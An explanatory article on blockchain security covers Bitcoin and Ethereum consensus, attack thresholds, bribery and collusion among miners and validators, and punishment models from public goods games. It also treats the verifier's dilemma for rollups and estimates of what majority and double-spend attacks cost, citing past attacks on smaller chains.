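# Bribery and collusion attacks on decentralized enforcement by validators and miners

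## How miners and validators enforce a ledger's rules

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers, called nodes, store and check in parallel, with no bank or company keeping the master copy. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the best-known blockchains, some participants are also paid to add new transactions. Bitcoin's miners compete by computation for the right to add the next batch. Ethereum's validators lock up coins and in return propose batches and vote on them. Anyone with the equipment or the coins can join without being vetted. The security of such a ledger therefore depends on whether someone can buy enough of the machines that enforce its rules, or pay their owners to misbehave for as little as an hour. The answer differs from rule to rule, because miners and validators have special power over only some of the rules.

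### Blocks and proof of work

To spend a coin on Bitcoin, the holder digitally signs a statement transferring it to someone else, and anyone can check the signature. But the signature cannot show that the holder has not already signed the same coin over to another person. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous paper that founded the currency, addresses this by giving everyone a single ordered history to consult, in which only the earliest spend of a coin counts.

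The ledger's history is stored in blocks. Each block contains transactions and a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the previous block, so changing an old block breaks the link to every block after it. To add a block, a miner must supply a proof of work, which is a number, found only by trial and error, that brings the block's hash below a target. Finding this number takes a vast number of guesses, but checking it takes only one hash calculation. The software adjusts the target so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, and the miner who finds it collects new coins and transaction fees. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the hashpower, the computing power devoted to mining the chain.

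Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment and the chain splits. Nodes then use a fork-choice rule to pick a branch. Bitcoin nodes follow the longest one, measured by the work that went into it, and drop the losing branch's blocks from the accepted history. When a competing branch replaces recent blocks in this way, the change is called a reorganization. A buyer can exploit a reorganization to commit a fraud called a double-spend. The buyer pays a merchant, collects the goods, and meanwhile mines a secret branch in which the same coins go back to the buyer. If the secret branch overtakes the public one, the payment to the merchant is erased from the accepted history.

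Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up. If p is the honest miners' share of hashpower and q is the attacker's, the probability is (q/p)^z when q is smaller than p and 1 otherwise, so no wait is long enough against an attacker with half the hashpower. An attacker with 30% of the hashpower who is five blocks behind has about a 1.4% chance of catching up. The merchant's actual risk is higher because the attacker has been mining in secret while the merchant waited. Nakamoto models that hidden progress as a Poisson variable with mean zq/p and averages over it, which gives a risk of 17.7% after five blocks. To reduce the risk below 0.1%, the merchant must wait 5 blocks against an attacker with 10% of the hashpower, 24 blocks against 30%, and 340 blocks, more than two days, against 45%.

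### Proof of stake and finality

Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in September 2022. The Ethereum documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes the current system, in which participants become validators by depositing a stake of 32 ether, the network's coin. The protocol divides time into slots of twelve seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch of a little over six minutes. For each slot, the protocol randomly selects one validator, the proposer, to publish a block and a committee of others to vote on it. Every active validator votes once per epoch.

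When branches compete, nodes follow the one with the greatest weight of votes, counting only each validator's latest vote. *Gasper*, the design Ethereum adopted from *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), pairs this fork-choice rule with finality, which Bitcoin lacks. A finalized block cannot be undone unless a large, specified share of validators breaks the rules.

Finality applies to checkpoints, the first blocks of each epoch. *Gasper*, the documentation page on that design, explains that a checkpoint becomes justified when validators holding two thirds of all stake vote for it as the successor of an earlier justified checkpoint. It becomes final when the next checkpoint is justified on top of it. If two conflicting checkpoints both became final, each would need votes from validators holding two thirds of the stake. Those shares add up to four thirds, so validators holding at least one third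 must have voted for both. Votes are signed, so the protocol can identify these validators and take their stake. A Bitcoin payment, by contrast, never becomes final in this way and only gets steadily harder to reverse.

Finality does much more to prevent conflicting histories than to keep the chain running. Buterin and Griffith (2017) note in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, the paper that introduced the mechanism, that attackers in full control of block proposals still could not finalize two conflicting checkpoints, but could stop the chain from finalizing anything.

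### Who enforces which rule

People speak of miners and validators as "enforcing the rules", and the phrase covers three different jobs.

Every full node checks transactions for itself and rejects invalid ones, such as a payment that lacks the owner's signature or spends coins the sender does not have. On Ethereum, each node re-executes every transaction in a new block before accepting it. Full nodes reject a block that fails these checks, however much work or stake backs it. But light software that downloads only block headers cannot run the checks, and Nakamoto conceded that an attacker who overpowers the network can fool such software with fabricated transactions for as long as the attack lasts.

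Block producers alone choose which valid transactions to include and in what order. The validity rules do not require a miner to include any particular payment. On Ethereum, the proposer commonly leaves the choice to a builder, a specialist that assembles a block and pays the proposer to publish it. This arrangement is still not part of the protocol, but developers plan to add it in an upgrade named Glamsterdam. At the end of November 2026, the upgrade was running on test networks and had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

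The last part of enforcement is fining block producers who misbehave, which only some chains attempt. Ethereum does this through slashing, which confiscates a validator's stake on proof of a specified offence. Bitcoin has no fines. A miner who extends a branch that everyone else abandons loses the block reward and the money spent on electricity, but keeps the mining hardware.

Suppose a cartel with 60% of Bitcoin's hashpower buys a car from Alice, waits until she hands over the keys, and then publishes a longer branch in which the same coins go to Bob, an accomplice. Nodes accept the new branch because it is longer and contains only valid transactions, so Alice loses her payment. The cartel can also freeze the coins of Dana, who has never dealt with it, by refusing to include her payments or build on any block that includes them. Her coins stay frozen for as long as the cartel holds together.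 But the cartel cannot spend them without Dana's signature, and nodes would discard a block with a forged one even if the cartel had 99% of the hashpower. The same limits apply on Ethereum, where a dishonest majority can reverse and exclude transactions. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a documentation page, lists the belief that an attacker could drain other people's accounts as a common misconception.

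This protection depends on which software people choose to run. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, argue that none of Bitcoin's rules enforce themselves, and that a signature rule has force only because participants ignore transactions that break it. They cite an accident in March 2013, when version 0.7 of the Bitcoin software rejected a block that version 0.8 accepted. The chain split in two because the two sides applied different validity rules. The mining community then agreed to abandon the longer branch, and some miners went back to the older version until the shorter branch overtook the longer one. Miners on the abandoned branch lost their rewards. No attacker was involved and the episode ended well, but miners resolved it by agreeing to set aside the rule that the longest branch wins.

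### One third, one half, two thirds

In Bitcoin, the important threshold for an attacker is half of the mining power. Ethereum has three such thresholds, measured in stake, because finality requires a quorum and the fork-choice rule does not.

| Share controlled | Bitcoin (hashpower) | Ethereum (stake) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one third | Can reverse a payment only with luck | Can halt finality; with control over message timing, can also finalize two conflicting branches, at the cost of its stake |
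| More than one half | Can exclude any payment and take back its own | Can exclude and reorder transactions and replace blocks that are not yet final |
| Two thirds or more | Gains speed but no new power | Can finalize any valid branch it likes and reverse finalized blocks |

The one-third figure follows from the choice of quorum. If finality needs a fraction s of the stake, anyone holding more than 1 − s can block it by not voting, while finalizing two contradictory decisions requires holders of at least 2s − 1 to vote for both. Raising the quorum therefore makes contradictory decisions harder to finalize but finality easier to block. At a quorum of two thirds, both thresholds equal one third. Ethereum counters blocking with an inactivity leak. After more than four epochs without finality, validators who fail to vote with the majority gradually lose stake until the rest again hold two thirds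 of the total.

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes how an attacker with 34% of the stake could try to finalize two branches at once by voting for both. Each branch then needs only half of the honest 66% to reach 67%. But the honest halves must each see a different block first, so the attacker also needs some control over how messages travel.

That dependence on the network is general. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that Bitcoin keeps its guarantees against any attacker with less than half the computing power, even while honest miners come and go, provided that messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no known bound, no protocol can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls one third or more of the network's resources. The argument for that limit divides the participants into three equal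 groups, with the middle group dishonest. Messages between the outer two groups are delayed for a long time, and the middle group tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. Each outer group, together with the middle one, appears to form a working two-thirds majority and must carry on, so the two outer groups write conflicting histories. By the time they find out, the dishonest group may have sold its stake.

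Attacks are possible below each of these figures. In one attack on Ethereum, a proposer with 30% of the votes publishes nothing in its own slot. It then releases its hidden block and saved votes just as the next proposer's block appears, so the honest block loses. Ethereum now gives a block that arrives on time a temporary bonus worth 40% of a committee's votes, which is enough to defeat an attacker with 30%.

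### Honest, rational and Byzantine participants

The thresholds specify how many participants can deviate before a guarantee fails, but they don't predict how many will. Researchers therefore make assumptions about how participants behave, and Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) describe two traditions in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*. Cryptographers assume that some participants are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol even when an alternative pays more. They assume the rest are Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate in any way, including by crashing, lying or sabotaging the protocol, even at a loss to themselves. Game theorists assume that everyone is rational and follows the protocol only when no available alternative pays more. A proof that Bitcoin is secure with an honest majority is therefore little evidence that it is secure when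 a majority would accept bribes.

Miners who care only about money may still follow the rule of extending the longest branch. Kroll and colleagues reason that if all the other miners extend that branch, a block mined anywhere else will probably be abandoned and earn nothing. But the same reasoning supports infinitely many other rules equally well, because a miner earns the most by joining whatever branch the rest have settled on. Honest behaviour is therefore a convention, and a cartel that holds most of the hashpower can announce a new rule and get the remaining miners to follow it.

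Suppose ten miners each have a tenth of the hashpower, and somebody wants to keep a certain payment out of the ledger. If six of the miners only leave it out of their own blocks, they merely delay it, since one of the other four will include it within 25 minutes on average. To exclude it for good, the six must also refuse to build on any block that contains it. Their branch will then win because they have 60% of the hashpower.

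If one firm buys the machines of all six miners, it has carried out a majority attack. It has paid for the hardware and bears any later loss in its value. In a bribery attack, the attacker does not need to own any machines. It offers money to the six miners, who keep their equipment and deviate from the rules for as long as the payments last. Karakostas and colleagues credit Joseph Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed account of such attacks. They distinguish bribes paid for the act itself from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The difference matters to a miner who doubts that the other five will join in, because under the second kind of bribe she may deviate and receive nothing.

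Miners can collude without an outside payer. Six of ten equally powerful miners, for example, might agree to ignore every block the other four produce. Once mining difficulty adjusts, each of the six collects a sixth of all rewards instead of a tenth.

The three cases can look identical on the ledger, with six tenths of the hashpower extending one branch and a payment failing to appear. Karakostas and colleagues observe that bribery is hard to identify in practice, especially when the bribe is paid outside the chain. The cases can also be combined, as when an attacker who already owns four of the ten miners bribes the two more needed.

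## The second-order free-rider problem and the case for automatic punishment

If six of ten miners take a bribe, one of the other four could expose them. Every user of the ledger would benefit, but only that miner would spend the time and money to do it. The same problem arises wherever people have to enforce a rule on one another, and economists and biologists study it with an experiment called a public goods game.

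### A public goods game in numbers

Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, ran the game with groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among all four players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 tokens and the other three with 24 each. Each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to its owner, so a player always ends with more by keeping it.

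Now suppose that Ann can pay 10 tokens to take 15 away from Erik. Cheating then leaves him with 29 tokens, less than the 32 he would get by contributing, so he contributes in the next round. Over the two rounds Ann collects 46 tokens, while Ben and Carla collect 56 each. If nobody had fined Erik and he had gone on cheating, each of the three would have collected 48. Fining Erik therefore makes Ben and Carla 8 tokens better off and leaves Ann 2 tokens worse off. In a longer game Ann would recover her costs, but she and Ben would each still do better if the other paid for the fine.

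Punishing cheats is thus also a public good. Someone who benefits from the punishment but does not share its cost is a second-order free rider. Ben and Carla contribute to the pot but do not fine Erik, and if everyone else did the same, he would go unpunished.

### Peer and pool punishment

Ann's fine is peer punishment, in which individuals decide after an offence whether to pay to punish it. In pool punishment, members pay into a fund in advance and an institution uses the money to punish cheats, as taxes pay for a police force. Collecting the money in advance makes second-order free riders visible, because the fund's records show who has paid. Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes to the pot, nobody can tell which players would have punished a cheat.

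In 2010 Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert compared pool punishment with peer punishment in a model of social learning, where players tend to copy whoever earns more. Pool punishers took over the population, displacing both cheats and peer punishers. But Ozono and colleagues point out that pool punishment was more stable only when the institution also fined people who did not pay into the fund.

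In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) modelled players on a grid who interact with their neighbours. Punishers contribute to a common project and also pay β into a punishment fund. Cooperators, the second-order free riders, contribute only to the project. Defectors contribute to neither and pay a fine γ, while cooperators pay a fraction δ of that fine. Punishers and cooperators are otherwise in the same position, so punishers do better only if β is less than δγ. If the fund payment is 1 and cooperators pay half the fine, the full fine must exceed 2. In Perc's simulations, cooperators wiped out the punishers at a fine of 1.99, and punishers wiped out the cooperators at 2.01. The fund could stay solvent with up to half the population defecting, but never while second-order free riders survived.

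Experiments with people gave similar results. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let participants choose between the two systems. Most chose pool punishment when it also penalized second-order free riders, although it cost them money even when nobody cheated. Ozono and colleagues gave each player 9 extra tokens to spend on a punishment fund and varied whom the fund punished first. When each token in the fund removed one token from an offender, groups cooperated highly only if the fund first punished people who had not supported it, then people who had not contributed to the pot. When each token removed three, the order no longer mattered, but groups still did worse if the fund ignored its own non-supporters. In the first of these experiments, the extra cooperation did not make the groups richer because they spent the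 gains on punishment.

*Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) models an exception, in which players see whether a punishing institution exists before they decide whether to contribute. Opportunists, who contribute only when they would otherwise be fined, can coexist stably with players who fund the institution, even if nobody penalizes those who don't fund it. In the paper's main example, only about 23% of players paid for enforcement, yet a random group of five had a 73% chance of full cooperation. This is because one paying member was enough to activate the institution for the whole group, which is a generous assumption for any enforcer that needs a large quorum.

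If fining non-payers is costly, people will free-ride on that too, and a third-order fine will need a fourth behind it. Models of pool punishment usually stop this regress by assumption. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), a central authority has exclusive control of the fines once it exists, which rules out free riding beyond the second order. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) objects that a fine for not supporting the fund presupposes a rule that people ought to support it, and the models do not explain where that rule came from. The paper also describes how, when peer punishment succeeds and nobody cheats, punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so the number of punishers drifts at random and may be too low when cheats return.

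### When the punishers are corrupt

A central authority that stops the regress is also a convenient target for bribes. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds bribery to the model of Sigmund and co-authors. The population contains cooperators, defectors, peer punishers, pool punishers and loners, who stay out of the game for a small fixed income. It also contains "corruptors", who contribute nothing and bribe the authority not to punish them. In the simulations, an honest pool punisher spends 1 on the common project and 0.7 on the punishment fund, while a corruptor spends 0.35 on a bribe.

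Without corruptors, pool punishers took over, and did so sooner when the central fine was heavier. With corruptors, heavy fines led to a worse outcome, in which the long-run population included 35% pool punishers, 20% loners, 19% corruptors and 11% defectors. Under weak central fines, peer punishers made up 93% of the population and kept cooperation high. The central authority also fines peer punishers, because they do not pay into its fund, so a heavy fine eliminates the only players who would have punished the corruptors. When Abdallah and colleagues added hybrid players, who both pay into the fund and punish cheats directly, these players made up 96% of the population even under severe central fines.

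This result depends partly on the bribe staying at 0.35 however large a fine it avoids. The authority also never refuses a bribe. A real official could charge more as the fine grew, which would reduce the advantage of corruption.

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, studied corrupt punishers, who punish defectors but defect themselves. In their model, players meet in pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects and either punishes defectors or does not. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán had found that corrupt punishers can sustain cooperation in a society, because they deter others from defecting and gain enough from their own defection to make up for the effort of punishing. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added a very small payment from cooperators to punishers and found that three outcomes can then be stable: everyone defects, corrupt punishers live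 off cooperators, or nearly everyone both cooperates and punishes, which they call righteousness.

Righteousness is stable when the penalties for defecting are severe for both ordinary players and punishers. But a population that starts with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing will, left to itself, end in universal defection or in corruption, and leaving corruption takes penalties that are both harsher and more equal. Even righteousness can decay, since cooperators who stop paying the punishers may spread by chance while there are no defectors to punish.

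The two models appear to disagree about harsh penalties because the penalties reach different players. In the model of Abdallah and colleagues, a bribe buys complete exemption from the central fine. In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model, other players also punish punishers who defect, so harsh penalties help because they reach corrupt punishers too.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) models a further danger, in which defectors can fund an institution that punishes cooperators. When the common project yields little but punishment is effective, these antisocial punishers take over in the model, so a working system of fines can also end up serving defectors.

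### Four premises

A blockchain protocol seems to avoid these problems because it has no official who could take a bribe, and it applies the same fine to ordinary and powerful validators. The case for automatic punishment rests on four premises, each of which could be refuted by a particular kind of fact.

- **Code punishes without a volunteer.** Once proof of an offence is in a block, every node deducts the fine, and nobody has to decide whether punishing is worth the trouble. The premise would be false if some necessary step were costly, unpaid and left to goodwill. Somebody must find the proof and submit it, for which some protocols offer a reward, and a block producer must include it. A provable offence that went unpunished because nobody took one of these steps would count against the premise.
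- **Offences leave proof.** A validator who signs votes for two conflicting checkpoints has supplied the evidence for its own conviction. The refuting fact would be a harmful act that leaves the same record as honest behaviour. Censorship is a candidate, because a payment may be missing from a block for innocent reasons, such as a slow connection.
- **The enforcers are too many and too independent to be bought or to coordinate.** A count of owners could refute this, if it showed that a few organizations control a third or a half of the stake behind thousands of separate validators. So could a case of independent owners jointly deviating for pay. The Bitcoin miners who agreed to abandon the longer branch in March 2013 did coordinate, but they did so openly to repair an accident, which is easier than organizing a fraud.
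- **The fine exceeds the gain.** What matters is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A validator that would lose 32 ether with a probability of one half expects to lose 16, so a bribe of 20 is enough. An offer or an attack profit larger than the expected loss would refute the premise. The protocol cannot take more than the validator has staked, while nothing in the protocol limits what an attack may earn.

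The first two premises address the free-rider problem and the last two address bribery, but the two pairs are not independent. A cartel that controls which blocks survive can keep evidence against its members off the ledger, so automatic fines work only if no such cartel has formed. Even a large fine does not deter an offence that leaves no proof. The argument only partly applies to Bitcoin, which has no fines and deters miners only through the loss of rewards and the falling value of their coins and equipment.

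### The verifier's dilemma

Enforcers can shirk the work of checking blocks, a problem that Luu and co-authors named the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Re-executing a block's transactions takes time that a miner could spend looking for the next block. Nobody pays miners to check, and a miner who skips the check loses nothing if the block is valid, as it nearly always is.

Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, estimated how much a miner could gain by not checking blocks when Ethereum still used mining. With ten equal miners, a new block every 12 seconds and a checking time of 3.18 seconds, a miner who skips the check while the other nine do it earns 12.2% of all rewards instead of 10%. Spreading the checking over four processors reduces that share to 11.2%. Alharby and colleagues judged the effect small at the block sizes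 of the time and expected it to grow with larger blocks. They also simulated a remedy in which a special node deliberately publishes invalid blocks. This made skipping less profitable, because a miner who builds on an invalid block loses the reward when the miners who check reject the new block.

In July 2015 an alert on bitcoin.org reported that many Bitcoin miners had begun to build on new blocks without validating them, which had allowed branches that broke the rules to persist. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, traced this to the miners' incentives. If checking takes any resources, miners have a reason to skip it, and their only reason to do it is the risk of building on an invalid block. That risk shrinks as other miners become more careful, so each miner can free-ride on the others' checks.

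Ethereum's validators no longer race to solve a puzzle, so a validator that skips checking transactions saves only computing costs. Skipping is therefore less tempting, but it is no easier to detect, because a validator that copies its neighbours' vote signs the same message as one that re-executed every transaction.

The dilemma is worse on optimistic rollups. A rollup is a separate ledger that executes transactions away from a main chain such as Ethereum and posts the results to that chain. An optimistic rollup treats a posted result as correct unless someone disputes it within a set period, usually a week. One honest watcher is enough to protect everyone, so each potential watcher has a reason to leave the checking to others.

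*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of watching Arbitrum One, one of the largest of these rollups. Running a node costs about $1 an hour. Posting or challenging a result requires a stake of at least 3,600 ether, about $9.8 million, and tying up that money costs another $56 an hour at 5% interest. The watcher earns nothing in return as long as every posted result is correct.

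A reward for catching fraud does not solve the problem. Suppose a watcher who keeps the full stake ready would receive $1 million for exposing a false result. At a cost of $57 an hour, the watcher breaks even only by catching one about every two years. If the threat of exposure deters all fraud, watchers earn nothing and should quit, which makes fraud profitable again. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, formalized this dilemma and concluded that existing rollups do not provide incentives for the behaviour their security depends on. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) draws the practical lesson that a rollup must reward checking, or punish inaction, whether or not the check finds an error.

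Several designs try to give checkers a reason to do their work. Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation, makes its nodes occasionally post false results so that checkers have something to find. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests, with a financial penalty for validators who answer wrongly or late. In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), watchers put down a deposit and enter a lottery by proving that they executed the transactions. The prize must exceed the cost of executing a batch divided by the chance of winning, so if one batch in a hundred wins, the prize must be more than a hundred times that cost.

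These schemes can turn an invisible omission into a punishable one, but they pay registered identities, and one operator can register many. Anchuri and colleagues worked out how far this limits the number of independent watchers. Suppose that a fixed reward R goes to A operators with one identity each, that running a node costs c, and that each identity costs a further d. The operators stay only if R/A is at least c + d. None of them gains from a second identity only if 2R/(A + 1) − 2d is no more than R/A − d. Both conditions can hold only when

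A ≤ 1 + 2d/c.

With c at $1.00 and d at $0.91 an hour on Arbitrum One, the scheme supports at most two operators. If the rollup tries to attract a third, an existing operator gains more by registering another identity, which needs no new node. Anchuri and colleagues show that the scheme could support 29 operators if each identity had to do much more computation, or 30 if the total reward fell once too many identities registered. But the same number of identities can also be stable when half as many operators hold two each, and their model leaves out collusion. Automatic payment for checking can therefore attract many registered checkers but few independent ones.

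### Refusing a bribe

A validator who turns down a bribe gives up the whole payment but shares the benefit of refusing with every other validator. Suppose 10,000 validators each own an equal share of a chain's coins, and an attack that needs 5,001 of them would destroy $10 million of the coins' value. Each validator would lose $1,000, so one offered a $1,100 bribe gains by accepting, even if its vote decides whether the attack succeeds. The attacker spends about $5.5 million to do $10 million of damage, and the 4,999 validators who received no offer lose $1,000 each.

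A validator who does not expect her vote to be decisive has even less reason to refuse a bribe. If the attack will succeed or fail regardless of her vote, refusing costs her $1,100 and prevents no losses. A much smaller bribe may then be enough, and some bribes are designed so that a successful attack costs the briber nothing. Slashing adds a private loss to each validator's share of the common loss, but only for offences that the protocol can prove, so a validator bribed to leave a payment out of a block may risk no fine.

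### Wages and public votes

Validators differ from the players of a public goods game in two ways that favour automatic punishment. They receive wages for enforcement, and those wages come partly from newly issued coins, which dilute everybody's holdings. Coin holders cannot opt out of the dilution, so nobody has to pursue people who refuse to pay into the fund, which solves the funding problem in Perc's model. But validators earn the wage by proposing blocks and voting, and one who copies votes without checking, or takes a bribe to censor, can usually still collect it.

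Validators also vote in public, under signatures that anyone can verify. A protocol can therefore easily detect an absent or contradictory vote, whereas players who rely on peer punishment cannot tell who would have punished a cheat. Public votes also help a briber, who can withhold payment until a signed vote proves that the validator voted as agreed. In an election with a secret ballot, a vote buyer cannot easily check how the seller voted.

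## What a majority attack costs

Bitcoin takes nothing from a miner who cheats, so its security depends on the cost of controlling most of the hashpower for a few hours. The economist Eric Budish first published an estimate of this cost in 2018. The later version, *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024), argues that the cost of an attack depends on what the chain pays its miners. A chain that protects a thousand times more money must therefore pay its miners a thousand times more for as long as it protects that money.

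### From free entry to the cost of an attack

Anyone can start mining, so miners join while mining is profitable and leave when it loses money. Let N be the total hashpower, c the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes a block takes, and p the reward per block. Entry and exit continue until

N × c = p.

Budish puts the average reward in the years before his paper at about $250,000 per block. If all miners together had spent only $200,000 per block, a newcomer could have earned about $1.25 for each dollar spent, so more would have joined until spending approached the reward. Miners were making about 200 million trillion hash calculations per second, but that number does not affect how much they spend. If machines become twice as efficient, miners run twice as much hashpower for the same $250,000. Spending does depend on the price of the coin. Since April 2024 the reward has been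 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees, and at $80,000 per bitcoin the new coins are worth $250,000. Each $10,000 rise in the price adds $31,250 to what miners spend on a block.

Now suppose an outsider rents A times the honest miners' hashpower, with A greater than 1, for the time it takes to mine t ordinary blocks. The attack is unprofitable if it costs more than the value V that the attacker can take:

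A × t × N × c > V.

The duration t depends on A. Bitcoin merchants commonly wait an hour, or six blocks, before releasing goods, and Budish assumes that the attacker spreads its fraudulent payments over another six. The attack therefore lasts at least 12 blocks. If the secret branch is still behind at that point, it gains A − 1 blocks every ten minutes until it catches up. An attacker with 5% more hashpower than the honest miners gains one block every 200 minutes on average, so its attack takes over nine hours and costs 59 times what honest miners spend per block. An attacker with twice the honest hashpower finishes in about two hours but pays for more machines than it needs, and its attack costs 24 times the honest spending per block. The attack is cheapest with 1.43 times the honest hashpower, or 59% of the total. It then takes 2 hours and 20 minutes and costs 20 times the honest spending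 per block, which is $5 million at a reward of $250,000.

Since N × c equals p, the two conditions combine into a third:

p > V / (A × t), or here p > V / 20.

The reward for every block must therefore exceed 5% of what an attacker could take. Protecting the chain against a $1 billion theft would require $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. Protecting it against a $40 billion theft would cost as much a year as the world produced in 2023. If the payments and the wait together took a week instead of two hours, the cost of protecting against the $1 billion theft would fall to about $48 billion a year.

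Budish compares this with the security of a bank. A bank does not need enough guards to defeat every possible gang, because police protect many banks at once and courts can jail a robber afterwards. A proof-of-work chain is protected only by the mining power running at the time, and it pays for all of that power even when a payment is small.

V, the amount an attacker can steal, is the most uncertain quantity in the argument. To steal $1 billion, an attacker must find people who will hand over $1 billion of goods or other assets that they cannot later recover. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (*Double-Spend Counterattacks*, 2020) point out that most exchanges ask customers for their legal identity, and that very large transfers may take place only between parties who already trust each other. Budish accepts that the law can deter an attacker in this way, but the chain then depends on the courts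 it was supposed to replace. He concludes that if large anonymous payments became routine, V would grow and the reward would have to grow with it.

### Losing the machines

The $5 million is a flow cost, the price of using hashpower for a few hours. An attacker who owns the mining machines may also suffer a stock cost, the loss of the machines' entire value. Since 2013, Bitcoin miners have mostly used chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function, and these chips become worthless if an attack destroys confidence in the currency.

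Budish estimates how much this adds. He assumes 40% of the reward, or $100,000 per block, pays for the machines and the rest pays for electricity. Mining machines lose value quickly and mining is risky, so he assumes the machines' owners need a return of 50% a year, or about 0.0008% per block. At that rate, $100,000 per block supports machines worth $12.5 billion. An outsider who had to buy that many machines and then lost them all would pay 2,500 times the flow cost. This may explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way. Ethereum's validators are in a similar position, because their stake is the currency itself.

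Mining machines can lose all their value even if the coin's price does not fall to zero. Suppose the price falls permanently by 20%, so that the reward drops from $250,000 to $200,000. Electricity still costs $150,000, so the amount left for the machines falls from $100,000 to $50,000, and they lose half their value. After a 40% fall, the reward would only cover the electricity, and the machines would be worth nothing.

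Yet Budish sees relying on a collapse to deter attacks as a weakness in itself. A collapse also hurts honest miners and everyone who holds the coin, and it creates a motive for sabotage, because someone who has bet against the coin in the futures market gains from the same collapse that would deter a thief. In April 2024 the open Bitcoin futures contracts on the major crypto exchanges were worth about $24 billion. A saboteur would have needed to bet against roughly half of that market to recover $12.5 billion from a complete collapse, and a bet that large would have been hard to hide. Hiding it becomes easier as the futures market grows relative to the value of the machines.

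An attacker could also lose its capital without a collapse. Courts could seize it, but then the system would rely on the law it was trying to do without. A protocol can confiscate coins but not machines, and even with coins, theorems limit what it can do against an attacker with two thirds of the stake.

When an attacker rents machines, the machines' owners bear the stock cost. Owners as a group should therefore refuse to rent to attackers, or charge for the risk. But a small owner, like a validator who is offered a bribe, gains little by being the only one to refuse.

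### Double-spends on smaller chains

By July 2024, according to Budish, nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum. Someone did double-spend about $10,000 of bitcoin during the accidental split of March 2013, but without controlling a majority of the hashpower. Smaller chains have suffered repeated attacks, including Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin, and Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum. Budish collected these cases, with losses taken from press reports:

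| Chain | Date | Deepest reorganization | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | 22 blocks, nearly 4 hours | $18.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | 140 blocks, half an hour | $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | 16 blocks, under 3 hours | $72,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks, 13 hours | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks, 15 hours | $1.7 million |
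| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks, about a day | Unknown |

Attackers also struck Bitcoin SV, another offshoot of Bitcoin, in June and August 2021, but the amounts they took are unknown.

The distinction between flow and stock costs helps explain why small chains are the victims. Many use the same hash function as a much larger chain, so an attacker can point machines at the small chain for a few hours and then return them to the large one. The machines keep their value even if the small currency collapses. Rentable hashpower is also plentiful relative to a small chain's total. In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues found that NiceHash, a hashpower marketplace, had enough for rent to match about 0.5% of Bitcoin's total, but regularly had 70 times the total for Expanse, a small currency.

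Recorded attacks also have not reliably destroyed a currency's value. Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the attack of May 2018 but rose after the one in January 2020. Litecoin Cash's price stayed fairly stable after six double-spends in July 2019. Some attackers took almost nothing, including one who double-spent about $10 on Expanse. Moroz and colleagues see this as a sign that the attacks were very cheap, though a theft that small could also be a test or an attempt at sabotage.

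### When block rewards pay for the attack

The $5 million estimate leaves out the attacker's income. Once the secret branch wins, the attacker owns the rewards for every block in it. In Budish's example, the attacker mines 20 blocks on average and collects $250,000 for each, or $5 million in total, so the net cost of the attack is zero. Budish proves that this holds exactly if the attacker's hashpower costs no more than anyone else's, mining difficulty does not change during the attack, and the price of the coin does not fall.

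Moroz and colleagues work out what happens when some of these conditions fail. If renting so much hashpower raises its price by a fraction κ, the coin's price falls by a fraction Δ, and the attacker must mine e blocks, the net cost is

(κ + Δ) × e × p.

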